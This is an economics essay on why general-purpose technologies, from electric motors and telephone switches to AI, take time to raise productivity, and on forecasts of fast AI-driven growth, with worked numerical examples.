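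In the early period, newer mills were more productive than older ones, even after allowing for their newer machines. If the explanation were that spinners were slow to learn how to run the machines, the mills with the most experience should have done best. Records of the buildings also suggest that owners were experimenting. Early mills varied almost at random in how many floors they had and how square they were, while later ones were much more alike. The pattern remains when Juhász and colleagues control for region, which matters because Napoleon's blockade of British trade affected some regions more than others.

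Britain's mills had largely settled on a standard design by about 1830, some 60 years after the first machines. In France, new firms enabled the industry to overcome whatever limits the old mills faced in reorganising.

### Price, quality and profit as other explanations

A new technology may at first be too expensive, work badly or not be worth buying, so slow adoption does not prove that organisations were the obstacle.

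Price affected how quickly factories adopted electricity. Devine reports that in 1891 electricity was usually cheaper than steam for factories that needed little power, but more expensive for those that needed a lot. According to David and Wright, electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–17, when electricity rates fell substantially relative to other prices. The high price of electricity explains why factories bought few motors in the 1890s, but it explains less well why factories that already had motors gained so little from them.

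AT&T tested automatic switches in the early 1900s and found that they saved little money and gave no better service than operators. It took about another decade for the switches to match operators for speed and accuracy. Some of the improvements they lacked were needed only because of the old system, such as equipment to connect automatic exchanges with manual ones. Even so, a better switch in 1900 would probably have led AT&T to adopt automatic switching sooner.

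Being a regulated monopoly may also have slowed AT&T down. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, because regulators let the company raise its prices to cover new equipment, which gave it a reason to invest. They also note that automation lasted from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows how fast competing companies would have automated. In the US, some small independent companies installed Strowger's switch well before AT&T did, especially in rural exchanges where it was hard to employ operators day and night. These companies had a stronger reason to automate than AT&T, and perhaps less to reorganise.

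Organisational problems can also make a technology unprofitable. A machine that costs $500,000 and saves $100,000 a year pays for itself in five years. If the owner also has to spend $700,000 on retraining and reorganisation, it takes twelve. Halving the price of the machine would cut the wait only to nine and a half years.

French cotton spinning gives the clearest evidence of the three cases that organisation delayed the gains, because the mills already had the machines. The evidence that organisation delayed adoption is weaker, because owners had other good reasons to wait before adopting both motors and telephone switches.

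### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make the early years of a new technology look worse than they are. When a firm retrains its staff or redesigns its procedures, it is making an investment that should pay off for years, but statisticians mostly do not count the result as output. Productivity therefore seems to fall at first. Later, the statistics overstate its growth, because the firm is benefiting from an asset that nobody recorded. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve.

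Suppose a firm's staff and equipment normally produce $10 million of goods a year. For two years, the firm moves a tenth of these resources from making goods to reorganising around a new technology. The new way of working then adds $0.5 million a year to its output.

| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded productivity (year 0 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | none | 100 |
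| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | 90 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | 90 |
| 3 | $10.5 million | none | 105 |

The recorded fall of 10 percent is an illusion, because the firm produced $10 million of goods and investment in each of the first three years. The recorded jump of almost 17 percent in year 3 is mostly an illusion too. The firm has invested $2 million in reorganising, and if interest and wear on that investment come to $0.3 million a year, the firm's inputs in year 3 are worth $10.3 million. True productivity is then about 2 percent higher than in year 0, rather than the recorded 5 percent.

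The dip in recorded national productivity is deeper but shorter when more firms reorganise at once. If 5 percent of firms like this one start each year, national productivity is 0.5 percent lower after one year and 1 percent lower after two, compared with no reorganisation. It returns to its starting level in the sixth year and ends up 5 percent higher after 22 years. If every firm started together, it would fall by 10 percent but be 5 percent higher by the third year.

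A recorded fall in productivity can also be real. The firm that automates only its shared task produces less for its money. A badly designed cotton mill wastes labour, and it creates no hidden asset unless somebody learns from its mistakes. Productivity figures alone are not enough to distinguish such losses from investment in a hidden asset. A dip before a boom is also not always a J-curve. Output per unit of capital in American manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919 before it recovered in the 1920s, but by Devine's figures almost half of that drop came before 1889, when factories had very few electric motors.

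There is little evidence yet on whether AI follows a J-curve. In *More than just plug and play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study of industrial AI in America by McElheran, Yang and colleagues, which argues that productivity gains take a long time to appear because firms have to restructure before AI creates value for them. They also cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues in which 70 percent of firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia reported using AI, but over 80 percent reported no effect on productivity. This might be the bottom of a J-curve, or many firms may not be using AI enough to gain or lose much, since most of the executives used it for less than two hours a week.

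If AI follows a J-curve, the firms that use it should also be investing heavily in other things. In Coyle and colleagues' British data, firms that used AI in 2023 had spent an average of £222,500 on software in 2021, compared with £56,900 for firms that did not, and over six times as much on advertising and marketing. This only weakly supports the J-curve, because the spending came two years before the survey asked about AI, and a few very large spenders seem to account for much of the difference. The figures also leave out training and reorganisation, the investments most likely to go unrecorded.

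### Better-managed firms and AI

Coyle and colleagues also tested whether well-managed firms adopt AI more quickly. They linked two waves of a British government survey to compare firms' management in 2020 with the technology the same firms used in 2023. The survey scores each firm's management from 0 to 1, based on how the firm solves problems, tracks performance, sets targets, and trains and promotes staff.

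The main analysis covers 1,292 firms that either used AI or said it was applicable to their business but had not tried it. About a third of them used AI. Firms with a management score one standard deviation (0.16) higher were about 4 percentage points more likely to use AI, after allowing for size, age, industry, region and productivity. Tracking performance and setting targets mattered most. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites decide on new products were nearly 6 percentage points more likely to use AI.

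In the same analysis, management scores predicted the use of cloud computing less than half as strongly as the use of AI, and did not predict whether firms used robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. Coyle and colleagues conclude that AI makes particular demands on management, perhaps because people have to keep checking its output and deciding how to use it.

This conclusion depends on which firms the analysis leaves out. Half of the firms in the linked survey said AI was not applicable to their business, and nearly two-thirds said so about robots. When Coyle and colleagues count these firms as non-users, good management predicts the use of all five technologies, and the link with specialised software is stronger than the link with AI. Neither version is clearly better. A hairdresser may be right that robots are of no use, but a badly managed firm may say AI is not applicable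 because nobody there has looked into it.

Firms also differ little in their use of some older technologies, so there is little variation to explain. Of the firms that either used specialised software or thought it applicable but had not tried it, 93 percent used it. The equivalent figure for robots is only 40 percent, which makes them a fairer comparison with AI. Management still did not predict robot use in the main analysis, and this is the best evidence that AI differs from at least some other technologies.

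Good management seems to help firms start using AI, but it may not help them move from a trial to regular use. Other things equal, firms that used AI did not have higher management scores than firms that had only tested it, although the estimate is imprecise. The survey ran from December 2023 to March 2024, when most firms had little experience with AI.

Coyle and colleagues suggest that management may be a binding constraint on AI adoption, but management and the other characteristics they measured explain only about 2 percent of the variation in AI use, which is far too little to show this. They also did not measure whether AI made well-managed firms more productive. An experiment could test this directly by giving many firms the same AI tools and only some of them help with reorganising, similar to the experiment that gave Indian textile plants free consulting.

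## Can AI shorten its own adoption?

Electric motors and automatic telephone switches took decades to pay off fully. Many people expect AI to be similarly slow, on an argument from history with three premises:

1. Past general-purpose technologies took decades to raise output, because people had to learn to use them, redesign their work and install new equipment.
2. AI requires the same kinds of learning, redesign and installation.
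3. This work will take about as long for AI as it did for earlier technologies.

If all three are true, AI will need decades to have most of its effect on output. The premise about timing is the most open to doubt, because an AI system can help a company plan, install and learn to use AI, whereas an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory.

### How much the history supports

Some past technologies, such as hybrid corn and 4G networks, did not take decades to spread. Slow adopters of other technologies also had reasons to wait that had little to do with reorganisation. Factory owners waited for cheaper electricity and farmers for better tractors, whereas anyone with a computer can already use AI at low cost.

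Self-driving cars fit the argument better, because they are AI and still took more than two decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have made the best-known case that AI will spread slowly, attribute this to safety. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars could only gradually expand their tests on public roads. Cotra and Narayanan discuss two resulting delays in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still has faults.

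The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, replies in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that future AI may need no more practice than a person does, or even less.

Even if AI learned to drive safely sooner, proving that it was safe would take just as long. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash every ten million miles. A new system would have to drive about 30 million miles without one before its developer could be 95 percent confident that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to cover that distance. A fleet of 1,000 would take about seven months, but the public would have to accept that many unproven cars on the road.

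### Where Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays

In the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from invention to economic effect into four stages and lists what limits the speed of each.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Researchers crowd into popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | The last details are hard, and capable models can be unreliable |
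| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades to unfold, even if its capabilities improve very quickly. In a 2025 guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They cite American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious.

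This is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement alone would speed up adoption, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could help in other ways. A more capable model does not change a hospital's approval rules, but an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, could collect the evidence and fill in the forms. The time saved depends on how much of the delay is work an agent can do rather than waiting for other people to agree.

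Narayanan and Kapoor draw some of their evidence from an older kind of AI. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complex models are harder to test for every situation. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

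The AI Futures Project objects that general-purpose chatbots have bypassed specialised tools such as sepsis predictors. A hospital had to buy a sepsis predictor, connect it to its records and train its doctors, but a doctor can type a question into ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The questions differ, since a clinical decision may concern a treatment or a dose, but the gap is large enough to show that a headline figure for use can be uninformative.

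Narayanan and Kapoor stress the difference between access to AI and use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. People had been slow to learn which model to pick, and now they no longer had to. Better design can therefore make some learning unnecessary, though changing a chatbot's menu is much easier than reorganising a hospital.

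### Amodei's list of limits

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), is far more optimistic but begins from a similar idea. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In the same way, Amodei argues, extra intelligence brings little benefit when something else is scarce, and five things can limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
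- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
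- **Physical laws.** A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei expects these limits to be strong at first and then weaken as AI finds ways around them. For example, AI might develop laboratory tests that replace some animal experiments, or help improve the clinical trial system. The essay considers the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works independently for weeks and can run as millions of copies.

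Amodei is less confident that AI can speed up economic growth than that it can speed up invention, because the economy involves more constraints from people. In his essay's "dream scenario", developing countries grow by 20 percent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year late in the twentieth century, but they could copy technology and ways of working that richer countries had already tried.

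*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts slower progress than Amodei does because it sees human imperfections and existing institutions and laws as tighter constraints.

Amodei has since predicted, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, although AI able to do most or all jobs may arrive well before the end of that period. He accepts that adoption will take years in some places but says such delays "merely buy us time".

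AI researchers seem to have expected a much longer wait. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report a 2023 survey whose median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 but would not fully automate labour until 2116. This 69-year gap is weak evidence about adoption, because rewording a question can move such forecasts by 10 to 15 years, and the gap was 104 years in a survey one year earlier.

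### AI agents as installers and trainers

Companies routinely hire people, and AI should in some ways be easier to take on than a new employee. Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, says that an AI system can read a company's messages and files in minutes. Copies of the same model can share what they learn, and an employer that has tested one copy knows what the others will be like. Patel concludes that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is shortcomings in the models. If so, adoption could speed up sharply once the models improve.

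Agents also need fewer changes to existing equipment than earlier technologies did. The powerful AI Amodei describes can use a mouse and keyboard as a remote worker would, so a company might keep its old accounting program. It could also control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. A dairy would still need a new heat pump to save energy, but it might not need new control software for an agent to help run it.

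Amodei replied to Patel that adoption would be much faster than for any previous technology, but "not infinitely fast". A large company has to complete a legal review, set security permissions and sometimes rewrite old programs that check new code before release. AI can rewrite those programs, but somebody has to ask it to. Individual developers and start-ups therefore adopt a tool like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months before a large food company does. This lag is much shorter than the decades factories took to reorganise around electric motors, but installing a coding tool is only the start of reorganising a company.

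Suppose fitting an AI system into a hospital takes 100 days of technical work followed by 90 days of legal and safety review. Sixty of the 100 days go into problems shared by all hospitals with the same records system, and 40 into local forms and habits. Once an agent has solved the shared problems at one hospital, the next hospital with that system needs only 40 days of technical work. If agents also work ten times as fast as people, those 40 days become four. The total wait falls from 190 days to 94, of which 90 are review. Agents could prepare documents for the reviewers, but the hospital would still have to trust the result.

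The local part may be harder to learn than this example assumes, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have never written down. A nurse may know which doctor always answers the phone, or when to ignore a form. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a lack of data would slow rapid automation but not stop it. Even after an agent has learned this knowledge at one hospital, it can copy it to another only if both hospitals allow it. The more private or commercially valuable the knowledge is, the less likely they are to agree.

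People may also have little reason to help with adoption. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, propose multiplying AI's potential gain by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how well an organisation's structure supports the use of AI and one for its staff's incentives. If both were 0.7, the firm would get about half of the potential gain. Cho and colleagues do not estimate these factors for real firms. An AI agent might suggest a better structure, but managers would have to give up some authority to create it, and employees may not teach a system they expect to replace them.

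AI companies still use people for much of this work. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they also work directly with farmers on recommendations for spraying pesticides. If agents start to do most of this work, it will be much harder to argue that AI will take as long to adopt as earlier technologies did.

### Whether the fastest adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users will determine the speed of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious ones. It cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know how to use their own models and face little regulation, so they can adopt new ones almost at once. The group accepts that factories and robots present more barriers, but expects AI to help overcome them.

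A few fast adopters may be enough to speed up AI research, but national output depends on all firms. If firms with a tenth of the economy's workers and capital doubled their productivity and nothing else changed, output would rise by 10 percent. For a larger effect, other firms would have to copy them or lose business to them.

Amodei thinks start-ups may sell the "glue" that helps older companies adopt AI and, if that fails, may take those companies' customers. French cotton spinning improved through a similar kind of replacement, but better mills took several decades to replace the bad ones.

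The time that replacement takes depends on how much faster the new firms grow. If their sales grow r faster each year than those of the old firms, with continuous compounding, the ratio of new to old sales multiplies by e^r a year. Going from 1 percent of the market to half therefore takes

ln(99)/r years

The new firms need about 15 years if r is 0.3, and less than five if r is 1. A software start-up might sustain the faster rate for a while, because it can serve another customer at little extra cost. A new hospital or dairy would need buildings, licences and equipment before it could win any business.

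Some organisations have no rivals that could replace them. For example, a start-up cannot simply take over air traffic control from the US government, and a slow court does not lose its cases to a faster one. Private firms that depend on such institutions may have to wait for them, even if the firms change their own work quickly.

### Checking as the new bottleneck

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that AI creates its own delay. Computers sped up calculation and the search for information, and people could generally trust the arithmetic. AI also produces legal arguments, computer code and other finished work, which can be convincing but wrong. Frey calls the resulting need for human checks a "verification tax".

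If a task takes a person h hours without AI, d hours to instruct AI and v hours to check the result, using AI multiplies the person's output by

h/(d + v)

Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a brief alone, or one hour to request it from an AI system and five to check it. With AI, the lawyer can produce 10/6, or about 1.7, times as many briefs. Making the request instant raises the multiple only to 2. Cutting the checking time from five hours to one, while the request still takes an hour, raises it to 5. If checking takes more than nine hours, AI makes the lawyer slower.

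Frey cites evidence at both ends of this range. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14 percent, in a job where answers are easy to judge. In a METR trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer with AI, largely because they had to write prompts, wait, and review and correct the code. That trial used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much today's tools help, but it shows that checking AI's work can take more time than the AI saves.

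Errors also do more damage when AI acts by itself. An agent can move money or delete a database before anyone notices the mistake. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing with invented citations, which opposing lawyers caught before the firm did. Frey also cites the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu, who argue that as the cost of doing the work approaches zero, people's limited capacity to check results and accept responsibility becomes the binding constraint.

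Some checking can be automated. At the software company that doubled its output of code changes, machines took over much of the review in less than a year. Where mistakes do little harm, a firm can also check only a sample, such as one in ten product descriptions. The burden of checking should therefore fall fastest where results are easy to test. In medicine and law, however, someone has to accept liability even if a second AI system approves the work, and insurers and courts may want years of evidence before they relax their standards.

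The tax could rise for a time. Junior lawyers learn to spot errors partly by writing first drafts. Frey warns that if firms stop hiring them because AI writes the drafts, there will eventually be fewer experts to check AI's work. The proposed remedy is better infrastructure for verification, including records of where each claim came from and what each agent did. Agents could keep most of those records, but people would have to agree on what counts as a sufficient check.

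Responsibility may also help explain why AI has not replaced radiologists. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet it employs 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Narayanan doubts that radiologists remain because they beat AI at any particular task, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

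### Adoption in late 2026

About three in ten US employees who used AI at work in the third quarter of 2026 used it every day. Gallup reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53 percent of US employees used it at least a few times a year, while 16 percent used it daily.

Adoption is similarly uneven among firms. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), but the share exceeds 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, no more than in the previous survey.

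AI's effect on national productivity is still small. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing quickly but that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they attribute most of the increase to causes that predate generative AI. Frey points to a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. By that measure, labour productivity grew by only 0.2 percent in the year to the end of 2025.

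Low intensity of use explains much of this. A rough formula for the gain in labour productivity is

gain = share of work hours that involve AI × share of that time saved

Narayanan cites a study which found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours involved it. The study put the productivity gain at 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI saved a quarter of those hours. If today's daily users, 16 percent of employees, worked with AI for half their hours and saved a quarter of that time, labour productivity would be about 2 percent higher. If all 53 percent of employees who use AI at all did the same, the gain would be nearly 7 percent.

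The AI Futures Project points out that hours of use can understate the value of AI, because one short conversation may change an important decision. Agents that work unattended make this problem worse, since a person may spend five minutes assigning a task that would have taken a day. Sales are another sign of value. Amodei says Anthropic's annual revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Customers are unlikely to pay so much more for something they barely use, but the heaviest users could account for much of the growth.

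The two sides expect different patterns in the next few years of data.

| What to watch | If AI shortens its own adoption | If the old costs still set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' use | Daily use quickly catches up with occasional use | Occasional use spreads, but daily use lags for years |
| Effects on profit | More firms report gains soon after better agents arrive | Gains depend mainly on years of experience and reorganisation |
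| Industries | Firms outside computing catch up within a few years | The gap between industries persists |
| Time from purchase to routine use | Falls with each generation of agents | Changes little, because reviews and retraining take as long as before |

AI use today is wide but shallow, and the share of firms where it affects profit is flat. Both findings fit the slower view better, but they are a weak test of whether agents can speed up integration, because firms have had little time to use the most capable ones. The share can also stay flat while gains grow at firms that already benefit, and competition may force firms to pass savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit. The most direct evidence would be the time from purchase to routine use, especially in hospitals, banks and factories, where a firm can't just give everyone a new tool and let them experiment.

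## How fast AI could raise output under each constraint

Forecasters cannot tell from late 2026 adoption figures how fast output will grow, so they have to use models. Their forecasts range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to growth of more than 30 percent a year. Much of that range comes from different assumptions about which steps will stay slow.

### The case for double-digit growth

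Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the arguments for and against very fast growth from AI that can do most human work. They asked whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent in a year, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. Moll and Imas consider even 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They list five assumptions behind forecasts of double-digit growth and argue that all five must hold. Adding one premise from Erdil and Besiroglu's models gives this argument:

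1. AI and robots soon take over most work throughout the economy.
2. Companies can add AI workers and machines much faster than the human population grows.
3. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, so work that still needs people does not hold output back.
4. Customers buy the extra output, and firms expect them to, so firms keep investing.
5. Cyberattacks and accidents involving AI do not destroy much of the gain.
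6. AI speeds up research, so technology improves much faster.

### How quickly machines take over work

Some tasks, especially physical ones, may need far more computing power and data to automate than others, so automation could take many decades. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of world output rising 10,000-fold over 80 years. That is an average of 12 percent a year, so if growth were steady it would never reach their 30 percent threshold. An objection that rules out 30 percent growth therefore does not necessarily rule out double-digit growth.

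They reply that the hardest tasks might need ten billion times as much training compute as the first economically important ones, but that cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would probably close even this gap within 30 to 40 years. They also point out that the last tasks to be automated matter most. If σ is 0.5, machines do their tasks at almost no cost, and people move to the remaining tasks, output is (1/f)² times its original level, where f is the share of tasks that people still do. If machines take over one percent of the original tasks each year, output grows by 2 percent in the first year, 4 percent when people still do half the tasks, and 23 percent when they do only a tenth. Years of slow growth would therefore not rule out fast growth later.

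Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* finds that growth in its own model may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. By the formula above, automating 30 percent of tasks doubles output, so output grows about 20 percent a year if the automation takes four years but only 2.4 percent a year if it takes 30.

Governments could also slow automation, for example by requiring people to supervise AI in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because the gains from breaking them would be so large. They note that England once banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints until England repealed the bans in the 1840s. This shows that it is hard to keep a technology from other countries, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country will restrict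 a technology at home, where a hospital cannot easily hide what it does from its regulator.

### Room for more workers and machines

Growth could be very fast even without better technology if AI workers were cheap enough to build. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a model in which labour has a weight of 0.7, capital has a weight of 0.3, and investment can pay for more of either. Output grows by more than 30 percent a year if the share of output that people save and invest is at least

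(c/150,000)^0.7

where c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work. They estimated c at about $15,000, from 2023 hardware prices and a rough estimate of how much computing the human brain does. The economy would then have to invest 20 percent of output, which is normal for a Western country. If the brain does ten times as much computing, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. At the rate hardware prices were falling, that tenfold difference would disappear in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, however, and assumes that enormous demand would not make chips more expensive.

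Limited land, energy and materials could limit growth. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that growth of 3.5 percent a year would make the world economy about 30 times larger in a century, and that the resources we use now could not support this. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. These figures leave plenty of room for growth, but they don't measure how fast people can build solar panels and power lines.

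China holds the record for building quickly, with growth of about 10 percent a year over long periods and a peak of about 15 percent. In a debate published as Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu treats such catch-up growth as a precedent for very fast growth elsewhere. The precedent is only partial, because China, like other East Asian economies, was copying richer countries. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that physical output could grow at least this fast after full automation, but slow construction would still hold it well below its theoretical maximum.

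### Spending on work that still needs people

In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle expects Baumol's cost disease to apply to AI, so that AI's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper. Coyle notes that buying an hour of good reading light took three hours of work in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is only about 2 percent of British GDP. Coyle expects people to value human relationships, trust and handmade things more as machine-made output becomes almost free.

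A falling share of spending does not itself limit growth. People can spend what they save on other things, and growth stays fast if machines can make those things too. Growth is limited when people want things that machines cannot provide, such as the company of another person, or that are scarce, such as a house in a particular place.

How much this limits growth depends on f and σ. The table uses the weak-link formula for free tasks and assumes that all workers move to the work that remains.

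| Share of tasks people still do (f) | σ | Total gain in output | Growth if it takes 15 years | Growth if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 100 times | 36% a year | 17% a year |
| 25% | 0.33 | 8 times | 15% a year | 7% a year |
| 50% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 7% a year | 3% a year |

Erdil and Besiroglu use the case where a quarter of tasks are still not automated to represent AI that is too unreliable to work without supervision. They accept that such AI would probably fall short of 30 percent growth, but it would still allow double-digit growth if automation took only 15 years. These gains are upper limits because no machine is infinitely productive. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold even with every task automated. Jones and Tonetti expect much slower growth, largely because machines take over the remaining tasks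 gradually in their model.

### Customers for the extra output

Fully automated factories still need customers, and Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that a shortage of them could stop automation before the technology reaches its limits. The paper comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks.

As machines take over tasks, more income goes to the owners of capital, who tend to spend less of it than workers do. Consumption therefore falls as a share of output, and investment has to rise to fill the gap. But firms invest mainly because they expect to sell more to consumers later. If they expect the consumer market to shrink, they may not find it profitable to automate the next task, and "the demand bottleneck becomes the binding constraint" (BIS, *Annual Economic Report 2026*).

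Suppose workers spend 90 percent of their income and owners of capital spend 40 percent. If labour's share of income is 60 percent, consumption is 70 percent of output. If automation cuts labour's share to 45 percent, consumption falls to 62.5 percent of output, and investment has to rise from 30 to 37.5 percent. Total consumption still rises by 18 percent if output grows by 32 percent, but it falls if output grows by less than 12 percent. The risk of falling consumption is therefore greatest when AI replaces many workers without making production much cheaper.

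This is a problem for the fastest scenarios, in which machines build more machines and investment takes at least half of output. Investors would have to pay for years of expansion before most final customers appeared.

Governments and central banks could respond to weak demand. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that AI may cause a slump by reducing workers' share of income, but that a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by loosening monetary policy. In the short run, though, AI makes it harder to keep both inflation and unemployment low. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, concludes that AI is unlikely to shrink the economy, since this would require extreme assumptions, but that weak demand could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

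Redistribution would also help. In the example above, moving 9 percent of output from owners to workers would raise consumption from 62.5 to 67 percent of output. But if the economy is already producing all it can, higher consumption leaves less for investment. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which annual growth is either 11.7 or 2.2 percent, depending only on how saving responds to automation.

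A lack of demand could plausibly slow growth during a badly managed transition, but it is a weaker reason to expect slow growth for decades, because a government can give people money much faster than a country can rebuild its factories and power grid.

### Damage, and faster research

Moll and Imas also warn that cyber incidents caused by AI could destroy economic value. If such incidents destroyed 2 percent of output every year, output would be 2 percent lower but its growth rate would not change. They would slow growth only if the damage grew faster than the economy, or if fear of another incident led companies to keep people in charge of work that AI could do.

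Research is a more important premise, because it could make growth keep accelerating. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output is

Y = A × K^β

where A is technology, K is the stock of machines and AI workers, and β measures how much output rises when K does. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculate that doubling research eventually raises A by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25 percent. Doubling both K and research therefore multiplies output by 2^(β+0.32).

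If people do the work and their number is fixed, β is about 0.4, and doubling machines and research raises output by only 65 percent. Growth slows because output rises less than investment. If machines can do everything, β could be 1, and the same doubling raises output by 150 percent. Each round of investment then raises output enough to fund a proportionally larger one. This explosive growth requires β above 0.68.

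Research may not expand that easily. Korinek and colleagues find that AI's effect on research adds well under one percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because research also needs physical tasks that AI does not speed up. They regard this as a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

Their result also casts doubt on Moll and Imas's claim that all five assumptions must hold. Growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15 percent a year almost entirely because AI takes over existing work, and faster research adds very little. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation of the cost of AI workers assumes no technological progress. Double-digit growth may require faster research to last for decades, but it seems possible for a few years without it.

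The other assumptions are harder to do without. If four independent assumptions each had an 80 percent chance of being true, there would be a 41 percent chance that all four were true. The assumptions are probably positively correlated, since more capable AI would make several of them more likely to hold.

### Output after 15 years

Suppose the frontier has long grown by 2 percent a year and AI suddenly raises its growth to 10 percent. The table compares output 15 years later under the limits described earlier. It uses the catch-up model for equipment turnover and allows one reorganisation every five years, with a gain of at most 20 percent each time. It assumes output rises in line with the productivity of the technology in use.

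| Limit | Output after 15 years | Average growth a year | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No integration limit | 4.5 times today's | 10% | 10% |
| 5% of equipment replaced each year | 2.3 times | 6% | 8% |
| Reorganisation cap | 1.7 times | 4% | 4% |
| Frontier stays on its old 2% trend | 1.35 times | 2% | 2% |

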